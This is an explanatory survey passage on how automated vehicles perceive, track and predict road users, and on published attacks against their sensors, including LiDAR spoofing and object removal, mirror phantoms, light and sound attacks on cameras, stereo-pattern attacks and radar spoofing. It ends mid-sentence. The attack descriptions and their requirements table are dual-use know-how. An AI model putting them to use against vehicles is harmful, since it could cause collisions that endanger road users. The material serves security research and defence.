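# How automated vehicles can be misled about the behaviour of other road users

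## How does an automated vehicle judge what others on the road will do?

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving, with or without human supervision. The software has to locate nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, predict where each will be a few seconds later, and choose a path and speed based on those predictions. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) describes much the same sequence for the company's robotaxis.

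The sequence can go wrong by accident, as when low sun washes out a camera image. People can also cause errors deliberately by sending a sensor a fake signal, changing how an object looks, or moving in a way that leads the software to make a false forecast. Security researchers have studied such interference for about a decade. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and on countermeasures. The harm an attack does depends largely on how the software handles the resulting error.

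A pedestrian is standing a metre back from a kerb, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The pedestrian may step out or may be waiting for a friend.

### Sensing and detection

A camera records the pedestrian's colour, outline and posture. Of the usual sensors, it is the best at telling a person from a post and the only one that can read a traffic light. According to the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), automotive cameras typically deliver 20 to 60 frames a second. A single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it, and a child close by can fill the same pixels as an adult farther away. With two cameras a known distance apart, the software can calculate depth geometrically, but the error grows with the square of the distance to the object. Darkness, glare and rain degrade the picture.

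LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach the pedestrian and return, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the point by 15 centimetres. LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works at night. It doesn't record colour, and its points become sparser with distance. According to the review, rain or fog can shorten its detection range by about a quarter. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits LiDAR with millimetre precision, while Waymo (2026), introducing its current hardware, describes centimetre-scale accuracy.

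Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of the objects that reflect them. It gets speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. Rain, fog, dust and darkness affect it little. Its spatial detail is coarser, so a person beside a parked van may merge with the van into one return. The Doppler shift also captures only motion towards or away from the sensor. Once the software subtracts the car's own speed, somebody walking straight across the car's path appears to be hardly moving.

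A detector, usually a neural network, uses these data to produce a bounding box around the pedestrian, which gives the pedestrian's position, size and heading. The detector also assigns a category and a confidence score.

### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, and designers can do the combining at different stages.

Raw-data fusion combines the sensor streams before any network has extracted anything from them. The software aligns the measurements in time and places them in one coordinate frame. This keeps the most information but requires the most exact alignment. At 30 metres, an angular error of one degree shifts a pedestrian's measured position by half a metre, roughly the width of a person.

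In fusion of learned features, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into arrays of numbers that summarise what matters for the task. The software aligns these arrays on a common grid, often a bird's-eye view of the road, and the detector uses the combined result. The distinction between this and raw-data fusion is loose in practice. The review lists BEVFusion, a well-known camera and LiDAR design, as raw-data fusion, although it merges features and fits the feature category better.

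In fusion of finished detections, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the resulting boxes using probabilistic rules. This loses some information, but engineers can see which sensor contributed which box, and the software can give less weight to a camera blinded by glare. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that feature-level designs most often reach the highest benchmark accuracy, while merging finished detections copes better with a failing sensor. No approach is best on every measure. Waymo (2024) presents redundancy among sensors as a safe backup, a claim that concerns faults and bad weather more than attackers.

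### From separate detections to a track

A single box gives the pedestrian's position at one instant, but not their speed. To estimate speed, the software needs tracking, which links detections of the same object across successive frames into a history called a track.

In each new frame, the tracker forecasts where every tracked object should now be. It compares each forecast with each new box, by distance or overlap, and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total mismatch, excluding pairs that are too far apart. An unmatched box starts a provisional track, which the software confirms only after further matches. The software continues an unmatched track from its own forecast for a few frames before deleting it, so that it can keep tracking a pedestrian while a lorry passes in front. Some trackers also compare appearance, or spread the match over several candidate boxes when a crowd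 makes a single pairing unreliable.

Once the tracker has a match, it must reconcile the forecast with the measurement, since both contain error. The classical tool is the Kalman filter:

new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K is the weight given to the measurement. For a single quantity it follows from the two uncertainties:

K = forecast variance ÷ (forecast variance + measurement variance)

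Suppose the filter forecasts that the pedestrian is 1.00 metre from the kerb edge, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The detector measures 0.70 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 1.00 + 0.8 × (0.70 − 1.00) = 0.76 metres. If heavy rain raises the measurement's standard deviation to 0.4 metres, K drops to 0.2 and the same measurement moves the estimate only to 0.94 metres.

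The filter also estimates velocity. When measured positions are repeatedly nearer the road than the filter predicted, its estimate of speed towards the road rises, even if no sensor has measured that speed. A single stray reading has limited influence, and the tracker may reject it as too far from any track, but the filter treats a run of errors in the same direction as motion.

### Prediction and planning

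Trajectory prediction forecasts an object's future positions from its track and surroundings. Formally it is a function from the past states of all agents (the road users in the scene) to their future positions:

(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = f(X₁, …, Xₙ, M)

Here Xᵢ is the recent history of agent i, including its positions, speeds and headings; M is the map, if the system uses one; and Yᵢ is the list of positions forecast for that agent. The function takes in every agent's history because road users react to one another. For example, our pedestrian is less likely to step out if a cyclist is about to pass.

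The simplest choice of f assumes constant velocity. If the pedestrian is 0.76 metres from the kerb edge and the track gives a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards the road, f predicts that the pedestrian will reach the edge in about a second and a half. If the car keeps its speed, it arrives after three seconds, when the pedestrian is predicted to be 0.74 metres into the road. Any error in the estimated speed causes an error in the predicted position that grows with every second of the forecast.

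Learned predictors usually return several possible futures with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance that a pedestrian waits and a 30 per cent chance that the pedestrian crosses. Researchers commonly train and test them on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with camera, LiDAR and radar recordings and 3D boxes around the objects. A common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between an object's predicted and actual positions.

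The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. A typical planner generates many candidate trajectories, discards those that break a hard rule, such as staying on the road, and scores the rest for risk, progress and comfort. The risk score depends on the forecast of what other road users will do. For example, a trajectory is penalised in proportion to the probability that it would put the car in the same place as a pedestrian at the same moment.

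A 30 per cent chance is enough to act on because the longer the car waits, the harder it must brake. To stop before reaching the pedestrian, it must decelerate at 1.7 metres per second squared if it starts at once, 2.5 if it waits one second, and 5, which is hard braking, if it waits two. Slowing early causes little delay and leaves the car able to stop or continue. The planner repeats the whole calculation several times a second, and a controller converts the current plan into steering and braking.

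The same calculation makes the planner sensitive to false forecasts. If the software wrongly forecasts that a pedestrian will cross, the car slows even though the pedestrian never meant to cross or does not exist. Braking for an object or movement that does not exist is called phantom braking. If the software wrongly forecasts that a real pedestrian will wait, the car loses the seconds in which gentle braking would have been enough.

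### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

The chain described so far is what engineers call a modular stack, a series of separate programs that pass readable results to one another. Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, a community project built on the Robot Operating System, both have this structure. Both are also open source, which makes them convenient targets for academic research on attacks. A researcher can inspect the box, the track and the forecast in turn to find where an error entered and where it stopped.

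An end-to-end driving model is one learned model that maps sensor data to driving decisions, replacing some or all of the separate modules. NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* describes an early example, a network trained to turn the pixels of one front-facing camera into steering commands. Tesla now uses this approach for the whole driving task. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company gave up its modular software, which had been much easier to debug, because human values proved too difficult to codify by hand. The British company Wayve also favours a single network, arguing that it adapts more easily to new cities.

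A vision-language-action model is a driving model built on a network that already handles images and text, so that general knowledge, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean, can inform its driving. Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research prototype based on Google's Gemini, produced planned trajectories, object detections and road layouts directly from camera data. Its developers reported that it was weak at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo still considers vision-language models too slow to control a vehicle in real time on their own.

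Waymo's commercial fleet uses a hybrid system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast network fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and learned features, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's own path. Waymo trains all three components together, passing error signals back through each, so the system is also end-to-end in that sense. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a model is trained, so a model with separate parts can still qualify. An article in Understanding AI concludes that the companies' designs differ less than their marketing suggests, but it relies partly on inference because none of the companies publishes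 its full architecture.

In Waymo's system, a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but its 2025 description links validation to structured outputs of the main model, including its list of objects. If the layer relies mainly on these outputs, it can block a path that would hit a listed pedestrian, but it offers much less protection when the list is wrong.

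A pure end-to-end model need not contain an explicit track or forecast, so an engineer studying deception may have no intermediate result to check. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that the risk rises where raw images directly determine a system's behaviour. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on how such systems are structured, and much of the experimental evidence concerns modular software. Zhang and colleagues excluded end-to-end driving from their survey.

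### What companies put on the road

For nearly two decades, engineers agreed that an automated vehicle needed several kinds of sensor to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts that Tesla rejected this view in 2016, reasoning that a car with enough computing power should be able to drive by vision, as people do. The company later dropped radar from its cars.

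Both approaches now carry passengers without a driver. Waymo began fully autonomous operation of its sixth-generation system in 2026. The design it had announced two years earlier had 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars. By August, the company had reported more than 200 million driverless miles. Tesla opened its two-seat Cybercab to riders in Austin in September. The car has no steering wheel or pedals and relies on "camera-based vision and sensors", according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Tesla then had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs. By November it had about 1,307, most of them still modified Model Ys, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Cybercab rides reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without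 steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Waymo's mileage shows that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can provide a safe driverless service at scale. Waymo argues that it also proves cameras alone are insufficient, but the mileage cannot show this because Waymo did not drive those miles with a camera-only car. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made the related argument that even the largest AI models hallucinate and a moving car cannot start again after an error. He was talking about rivals' single end-to-end systems, which are a separate matter from the choice of sensors, although Tesla uses both an end-to-end system and cameras alone.

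### The vocabulary of attack

Learned models have a weakness that does not depend on faulty hardware. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard formulation an attacker looks for a change δ to an input x such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ smaller than a set limit

where f is the model. Early work altered the pixels of digital images by amounts too small for people to notice. On the road an attacker seldom has access to the pixels, so researchers turned to adversarial objects and patches: physical objects or printed patterns designed to make a learned model err. These can be conspicuous to a passer-by and still work. Spoofing is different in kind. It means sending a sensor a counterfeit signal so that it reports something false, and it corrupts the data before any model has processed them.

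In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, including its parameters, and can use them to calculate which change to the input increases the error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, but may query the system repeatedly and learn from its outputs, or design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. White-box results are therefore closer to an upper bound on what an attacker could do, particularly against a company that keeps its software secret.

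A printed pattern also has to survive a changing view, since the approaching car sees it from new distances and angles and in varying light. The usual answer, expectation over transformation, is to optimise over many viewing conditions at once:

choose δ to maximise the average, over conditions t, of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t is a simulated change of view, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the model is. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone, but it works across more views. Even so, Zhang and colleagues judge attacks on moving vehicles at a distance to be difficult, though possible.

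Many papers test only whether an attack makes the model err, which is model-level success. System-level success requires a change in what the whole vehicle does. An error may not cause one because another sensor outweighs it, the tracker discards it, or it concerns an object too far away to affect the plan. System-level success also depends heavily on continuity, meaning how reliably an attack sustains its error over successive frames. An attack that succeeds in 90 per cent of frames has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in ten frames running if each frame is independent. Real frames resemble one another, so successes tend to cluster, and a tracker that carries objects across missed frames can fill the gaps. In their diagrams of how errors spread, Zhang and colleagues rate continuity as medium at best when an attack succeeds in under 90 per cent of frames, but allow tracking to raise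 it to high. These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured such a threshold across vehicles.

Recorded data such as nuScenes can show that a model has been misled, but the other road users in a recording do not react to the tested car. To see the consequences, researchers need a closed loop, in which the car's braking or swerving changes what happens next. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, provides one without putting anyone at risk, but its sensors and pedestrians are simulated.

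## How can one sensor be made to report something false?

Each of the main sensors measures light or radio waves from outside the car and has only limited means of checking their source. An attacker can add waves, redirect the real ones or drown them out. Researchers have studied these attacks longest and published the most complete measurements for LiDAR.

### Counterfeit LiDAR returns

A LiDAR locates each point from the direction in which it fired a pulse and the time the pulse took to return. If a stronger pulse from another source reaches the receiver, the LiDAR uses the wrong delay and records a point where there is nothing. It may also lose the point from the real reflection, so the same technique can create objects and remove them.

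The first published attack, in 2015, recorded the LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. This method can't place a false point nearer than the attacker. A pulse takes 67 billionths of a second to reach an attacker 20 metres away, and even an instant reply gets back to the LiDAR 133 billionths of a second after the pulse left, exactly when a reflection from the attacker's position would. The false point also lies in the attacker's direction, so a car driving towards it would reach the attacker first.

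To put a phantom in front of the car, an attacker has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, so they must know in advance when the sensor will scan each direction. Older LiDARs sweep with fixed timing, which an attacker can measure with a light detector and use to predict later pulses. This method is called synchronised spoofing. In 2017, researchers used it to inject about ten points into the data of a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR then common in research.

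In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested whether spoofed points could fool an object detector as well as the sensor. They increased the number of spoofed points to about 60 but found it difficult to fool the learned detector in Baidu's Apollo with simple spoofing, so they used white-box knowledge of the detector to calculate where the points should go. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), this produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the Apollo vehicle. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the claimed success rate as 75 per cent. This is a model-level figure that depends on the attacker being able to place each point as calculated.

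Later attacks did not need white-box knowledge of the detector. A detector has to recognise distant or half-hidden cars from very few points, so an attacker can fake a nearby car with an equally sparse pattern, even though a real car at that distance would return far more points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports a black-box attack of this type with at most 200 stable points, again on a VLP-16.

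Most earlier work relied on one sensor and assumed that attackers could place points in its data, though nobody had measured how well they could do so. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs with three types of detector trained on five datasets. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's data and drew recognisable shapes of a car, a person and a piece of text. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the phantom has the shape of a real object. But the VLP-16 was the only LiDAR they tested that was vulnerable to injection of a chosen pattern. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* quotes Sato as attributing this vulnerability to first-generation LiDARs in general, which is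 broader than the paper's finding.

### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Newer LiDARs have two features that also protect against attackers, though manufacturers added them mainly to stop nearby sensors from picking up one another's pulses.

Timing randomisation shifts when the LiDAR fires each pulse by a small, unpredictable amount. If an attacker's guess is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the false point lands 15 metres from where the attacker intended. The error differs from pulse to pulse, so the false points scatter and do not form a car. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDARs and marks this feature on five of the six newer models and none of the three older ones.

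Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR check whether a return came from its own pulses. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), infer that the LiDAR sends pulses in pairs, randomly varies the gap between them, and accepts a return only if its gap matches. They list three LiDARs with the feature, the Livox Mid-360 and Hesai's XT32 and AT128.

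Both features are effective against a phantom that depends on accurately placed points. They are less effective at stopping an attacker from hiding a real object, because that does not require placing points accurately. Early removal attacks did depend on synchronisation. They moved an object's points far into the distance, or so close to the sensor that the software discarded them, and timing randomisation stops both methods. An attacker can instead overwhelm the receiver. An early attempt with a continuous beam hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds.

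High-frequency removal, which Sato and colleagues introduced in 2023, was far more effective. The attacker sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, without needing to know anything about its scan. Nearly every measurement picks up a false pulse at an arbitrary moment, which turns the affected part of the point cloud into noise. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. The damage is hard to repair afterwards because, as *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains, the false points in the finished cloud are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones.

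Fingerprinting does blunt this attack, and success fell to 2.1 per cent against LiDARs that had it. The remaining successes were apparently lucky matches. If the sensor tolerates a small error in the gap between pulses, then ideally

chance of a match = tolerated error ÷ interval between attack pulses

up to a maximum of 1. Faster pulses should therefore match more often, but they also overheat the attacker's laser, which weakens until the genuine reflection outshines it. In the 2025 paper, Sato and colleagues avoided this by firing intensively only while the LiDAR was facing the object they wanted to hide. The attacker then needs a rough idea of the scan but no exact prediction. On three commercial LiDARs this adaptive version removed at least 96 per cent of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. At 30 metres such a window is more than 10 metres wide, or about three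 traffic lanes.

A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder to match by luck, but it would need more pulses and therefore more laser power. That could endanger people's eyes, and keeping the power within a safe limit would shorten the sensor's range. Fingerprinting has therefore made it harder, but not impossible, for attackers to remove real objects from the sensor's data. Timing randomisation appears to have stopped them from adding precisely placed fake objects, at least on the sensors tested so far.

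### From the laboratory to a moving car

Until 2025, nearly all of these results came from stationary sensors at close range. Sato and colleagues surveyed the earlier experiments and found that the longest distance was 15 metres and the fastest approaching target moved at 5 km/h.

The main difficulty on a road is aiming the laser. At 100 metres, an error of one degree makes it miss by about 1.7 metres. In the team's tests, software could find the LiDAR in ordinary camera images at 5 metres but not at 10. But a LiDAR has to emit light, which an infrared camera can detect from much farther away. The researchers tracked that light to keep their laser on a car approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres. The attack equipment cost about $2,300 in off-the-shelf parts, although the team also used laboratory instruments worth several thousand dollars.

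High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The adaptive version for fingerprinted LiDARs succeeded 100 per cent of the time until the car was 40 metres away. Injection also worked at 60 km/h, adding more than 1,000 false points, but it relied on synchronisation and therefore required older sensors.

A car travelling at 60 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to close from 110 to 20 metres, or about 54 consecutive sweeps of a LiDAR that turns ten times a second. That is far longer than a tracker would normally keep an object it could no longer detect. If the car detects the object again at 20 metres, it must slow at about 7 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road and leaves no distance for reaction.

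The team also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. With its LiDAR data suppressed, the vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and hit a mock car. The attack therefore worked against the whole driving system, but under easier conditions than the headline speed suggests. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain on their project page that they ran the removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, at night and on a private road. The high-speed results and the collision therefore come from separate experiments. The vehicle carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, a first-generation LiDAR, and the attack assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

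Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to create a phantom object less than 5 metres from a car that has modern sensors and robust detectors, because an attacker controls too few LiDAR points over too narrow an angle. Hiding a real object from the LiDAR is the more credible threat to a newer car.

### Mirrors, shadows and electrical interference

Some attacks on LiDAR use mirrors instead of lasers. When a pulse hits a mirror, it travels on to another object and comes back by the same route. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so if a mirror 10 metres ahead reflects a parked car 8 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a car 18 metres ahead, behind the glass. Neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting can reject this phantom car, because the light is the LiDAR's own. A mirror can also hide an obstacle by deflecting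 the pulses so that none return.

Selma Yahia, Ildi Alla and colleagues tested both effects on a full vehicle running Autoware. In their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they report that small mirrors costing under $60 produced false detections that the software classified as a vehicle with a score of 74 per cent. Some of these errors passed through the planner and caused emergency braking. The phantom depends on the positions of the mirror, the reflected object and the car, so it shifts or disappears as the car moves. It is also dim. In the recordings for *MirrorGuard* (2026), phantom points had only 14 to 17 per cent of the brightness of the background at the same range, and a reflected white car measured 13.5 per cent.

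Missing LiDAR points can mislead a detector, just as extra ones can. A real object blocks pulses that would have hit the road behind it, which leaves a shadow in the point cloud. Detectors learn to associate these shadows with objects. Reflective sheets lying on the road leave a similar gap because they send pulses away from the sensor. In tests at 1 to 14 metres, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used this effect to make detectors report objects that were not there (*Invisible but Detected*, 2025). *MirrorDrift* (2026) instead uses moving mirrors to target the software that works out the car's own position from LiDAR scans.

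An attacker can also disturb the sensor's electronics with electromagnetic interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes interference that reaches the circuits that receive the laser light, the parts that steer the beam and the internal monitoring sensors, even in devices that have passed strict interference tests. This is a different class of attack from laser spoofing, because a defence that checks only incoming light would not cover it.

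### Light and sound against cameras

A camera records whatever light enters its lens, because it emits no pulse of its own that it could check for. The crudest attack is to dazzle it with strong light, which saturates the pixels and hides whatever is behind the glare, much as low sun does. The software may detect that the image is useless, in which case the car can slow down or rely on other sensors.

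Patterned light is harder to notice. Many image sensors expose their rows of pixels one after another, so a light that flickers within a single frame brightens some rows but not others. This creates bands across the picture that nobody standing in the road would see. The attacker has to keep the light aimed at a small, moving lens and synchronised with the camera. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Blinded by the Beam* that earlier laser attacks on cameras were hard to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment.

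An attack that uses infrared light is harder for people to notice. Silicon image sensors respond to wavelengths just beyond the red end of human vision. Cameras normally have a filter to block these wavelengths, but if it lets some through, a lamp that looks dark to a pedestrian appears as a coloured spot in the image. How well this works depends on the filter, so a result from one camera is weak evidence about another. Projecting images of signs or people is a different kind of attack, because it changes the visible scene while the camera works normally.

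Sound can corrupt an image if the camera has a stabiliser. The stabiliser measures the camera's shaking with a motion sensor, in which a small mass vibrates on a chip, and moves the lens or adjusts the image to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate as if the camera were turning, so the stabiliser corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the image. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed that suitable blur could make object detectors miss an object, report one that wasn't there or put one in the wrong category. They tested four academic detectors and the one in Apollo.

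The attack only affects cameras with a motion-based stabiliser. The sound must match the motion sensor in the particular device, and it weakens with distance and competes with road and wind noise. The attacker can influence the direction and amount of blur, but has much less control over how the blur changes the detector's output.

### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

A system with two cameras calculates depth by finding the same detail in both images. The detail sits at slightly different places in the two pictures, and this offset, called the disparity, gives the distance:

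Z = f × B ÷ d

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity. To find d, the software tries a range of offsets and chooses the one with the lowest matching cost C, which measures how much the two image patches differ.

Stripes undermine this search. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s)

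for any whole number n, where x is a pixel in the left image. Several offsets fit about equally well, and the software has little basis for choosing among them. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart. A lorry 25 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If its rear doors carry a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels in the image, a disparity of 25 fits too and puts the doors at 20 metres. So does a disparity of 15, which puts them at 33.

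In September 2026 a team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida announced that the weakness affects a wide range of stereo systems, including traditional algorithms and learned models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. According to the university's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so it doesn't show how often a car would brake because of the problem.

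It is less clear how large a pattern has to be. The Florida team says that a small, well-placed one can be enough. *DepthVanish* found that simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect, as the model estimated a true distance of 7 metres as 7.1. Its attack needed a more carefully structured pattern. Both results can be right if the choice of pattern matters more in a small area, where the surroundings help the software find the right match. But they suggest that ordinary stripes will often do no harm.

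*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) extends the approach with a texture that covers an object's surface and is optimised for many viewpoints. The texture is meant to give the object the apparent depth of its background, so that it disappears from the depth map. The attack worked in simulation and in real stereo recordings, and it caused a full driving stack to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. Missing an obstacle is a more dangerous error than a false braking point, but the attacker must cover the object in advance. None of these patterns affects a car that measures distance by LiDAR alone.

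### Changing what the sensor faces

An attacker who can touch the car has simpler options. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that alter the scene from those that alter the camera, for example with stickers or added optics. The paper itself studies scratches on the lens. Because the alteration stays on the camera, the attacker does not have to follow the car.

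Marco Calipari, Michael Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and LiDARs with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. The sensor still produces a clear picture or point cloud, but it shows a different direction from the one the software assumes. With a shift of 20 degrees, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead appears about 10 metres to one side. The researchers presented this method, called the perspective-shift attack, at VehicleSec in August 2026.

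People and cars remain recognisable to a detector because their appearance changes little. The abstract published by USENIX reports only a minor effect on detection confidence, even though the objects' positions changed. The effects were larger on lane detection and on LiDAR odometry, which estimates the car's own movement by comparing successive scans. If the view is turned by 20 degrees, a car driving straight ahead seems to be drifting sideways, and correcting for that drift can take it into the opposite lane. The team tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle.

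Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that the attacker has to put the film on the sensor by hand, but that the sensors are on the outside of the car and few owners inspect them. A fleet operator that checks and cleans its vehicles daily is more likely to find the film. The constant error is another weakness of the attack, because a fixed 20-degree difference from the map, the steering angle or an uncovered sensor should be easy to measure.

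### False distance and speed in radar

Most automotive radars send a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily during a short sweep, called a chirp. By the time a reflection returns, the frequency being sent has moved on. The difference between the two, the beat frequency b, gives the distance:

b = 2 × S × d ÷ c

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises, d is now the distance and c the speed of light. For speed, the radar compares the reflection's phase, its position within the wave cycle, from one chirp to the next. A steady change in phase means that the object is approaching or receding.

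A device that shifts the frequency of the radar wave before returning it therefore changes the apparent distance. A frequency shift can make an object seem nearer or farther, whereas a LiDAR relay can only add delay, which makes it seem farther. If the returned wave also changes phase steadily from chirp to chirp, the radar reports a false speed. The false distance and speed have to agree, because the tracker could reject a phantom that comes 10 metres closer every second while its Doppler shift indicates a stationary object.

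*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a reflector that uses a radar's own signal to make it report a false distance and speed. Earlier devices generated counterfeit chirps and had to send them at exactly the right moment. The reflector needs no synchronisation because it returns the chirps the radar has just sent, shifting their frequency to set both values together. The team demonstrated the device against commercial radars in realistic driving scenarios.

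*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that transmits its own signal to a radar without knowing the radar's settings beforehand. The system receives the radar's signal, estimates how its chirps are built and adapts the attack in real time. It added false objects to the radar's output, removed real ones and moved others to new positions. The removal matters most, because earlier radar attacks had only created false objects. The results come from a working radio prototype rather than simulation alone, but they cover only the radar's list of detections, not the response of a whole car.

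Direction is harder to fake than distance. A radar works out direction from tiny differences in when the wave reaches each antenna, so a false object created by a single device normally appears in the direction of that device. An attacker on the pavement can make a false car appear at almost any distance in that direction, but would have to be in or above the lane to make one appear directly ahead.

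### What each attack needs

| Attack | Access and knowledge | Aim and proximity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR phantom from timed pulses | No contact; exact knowledge of the scan | Must follow the sensor; shown from the roadside at 60 km/h | Good on older LiDARs; timing randomisation breaks it |
| LiDAR removal by rapid pulses | No contact; rough knowledge of the scan if the sensor uses fingerprinting | Must follow the sensor; shown from 110 metres | At least 96 per cent down to 20 metres |
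| Mirror or reflective sheet | No contact | No tracking; tied to one place | Lasts only while the angles are right |
| Light into a camera | No contact; patterned light also needs the camera's timing | Must stay on the lens | Falls away when aim or timing slips |
| Sound against a stabiliser | No contact; needs a vulnerable motion sensor | Must be near enough to be loud | Uncertain on a moving car |
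| Repeated pattern against stereo depth | No contact; must mark or light up an object | No tracking if the pattern is on the object | Varies with distance and viewing angle |
| Film over a sensor | Physical contact | No aim afterwards | Constant until somebody removes it |
| Radar spoofing | No contact; some designs estimate the radar's settings themselves | Must be inside the beam; phantom lies in the attacker's direction | Can last while the car stays in the beam |

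Attackers who stay away from the car mostly have to keep a beam on a small moving target. Those who touch the car or prepare the road in advance avoid that problem, but they give up control over when the error occurs and often over which error it is. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between continuity and precision, which is how closely the attacker controls the error. High-frequency removal has high continuity but little precision because it erases whatever is in the window. A synchronised phantom is precise, but only on a type of LiDAR that manufacturers have moved away from. For a car with a recent LiDAR, the danger with the strongest evidence in this group of attacks is that the sensor stops reporting an obstacle for several seconds.

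## Does combining sensors stop these attacks?

The main argument for sensor fusion as a defence, and a good one, is that cameras, LiDARs and radars measure different things, so interference that corrupts one of them usually leaves the others unaffected. For example, if a laser removes a parked car from a LiDAR's point cloud, the car still appears in the camera image, and software that uses both sensors can still brake for it.

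A rough calculation shows how much combining sensors can help. Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians, for unrelated reasons, and the car reacts if either finds one. The car then misses 0.25 per cent of pedestrians. An attacker who blinds the LiDAR completely raises that figure to 5 per cent. On a car with only a LiDAR, the same attack would raise it from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

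Two benchmarks, published in 2023 and 2024, support the argument. Zhang and colleagues cite them as showing that fusion makes detectors more robust against attacks on a single sensor, but they don't report by how much. In their diagrams of how errors spread, most LiDAR spoofing attacks get past fusion only if the LiDAR dominates the combined result, which is easier to achieve than it sounds.

### When the most precise sensor is wrong

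Software can combine two measurements of the same distance much as a Kalman filter combines a forecast with a measurement, by weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

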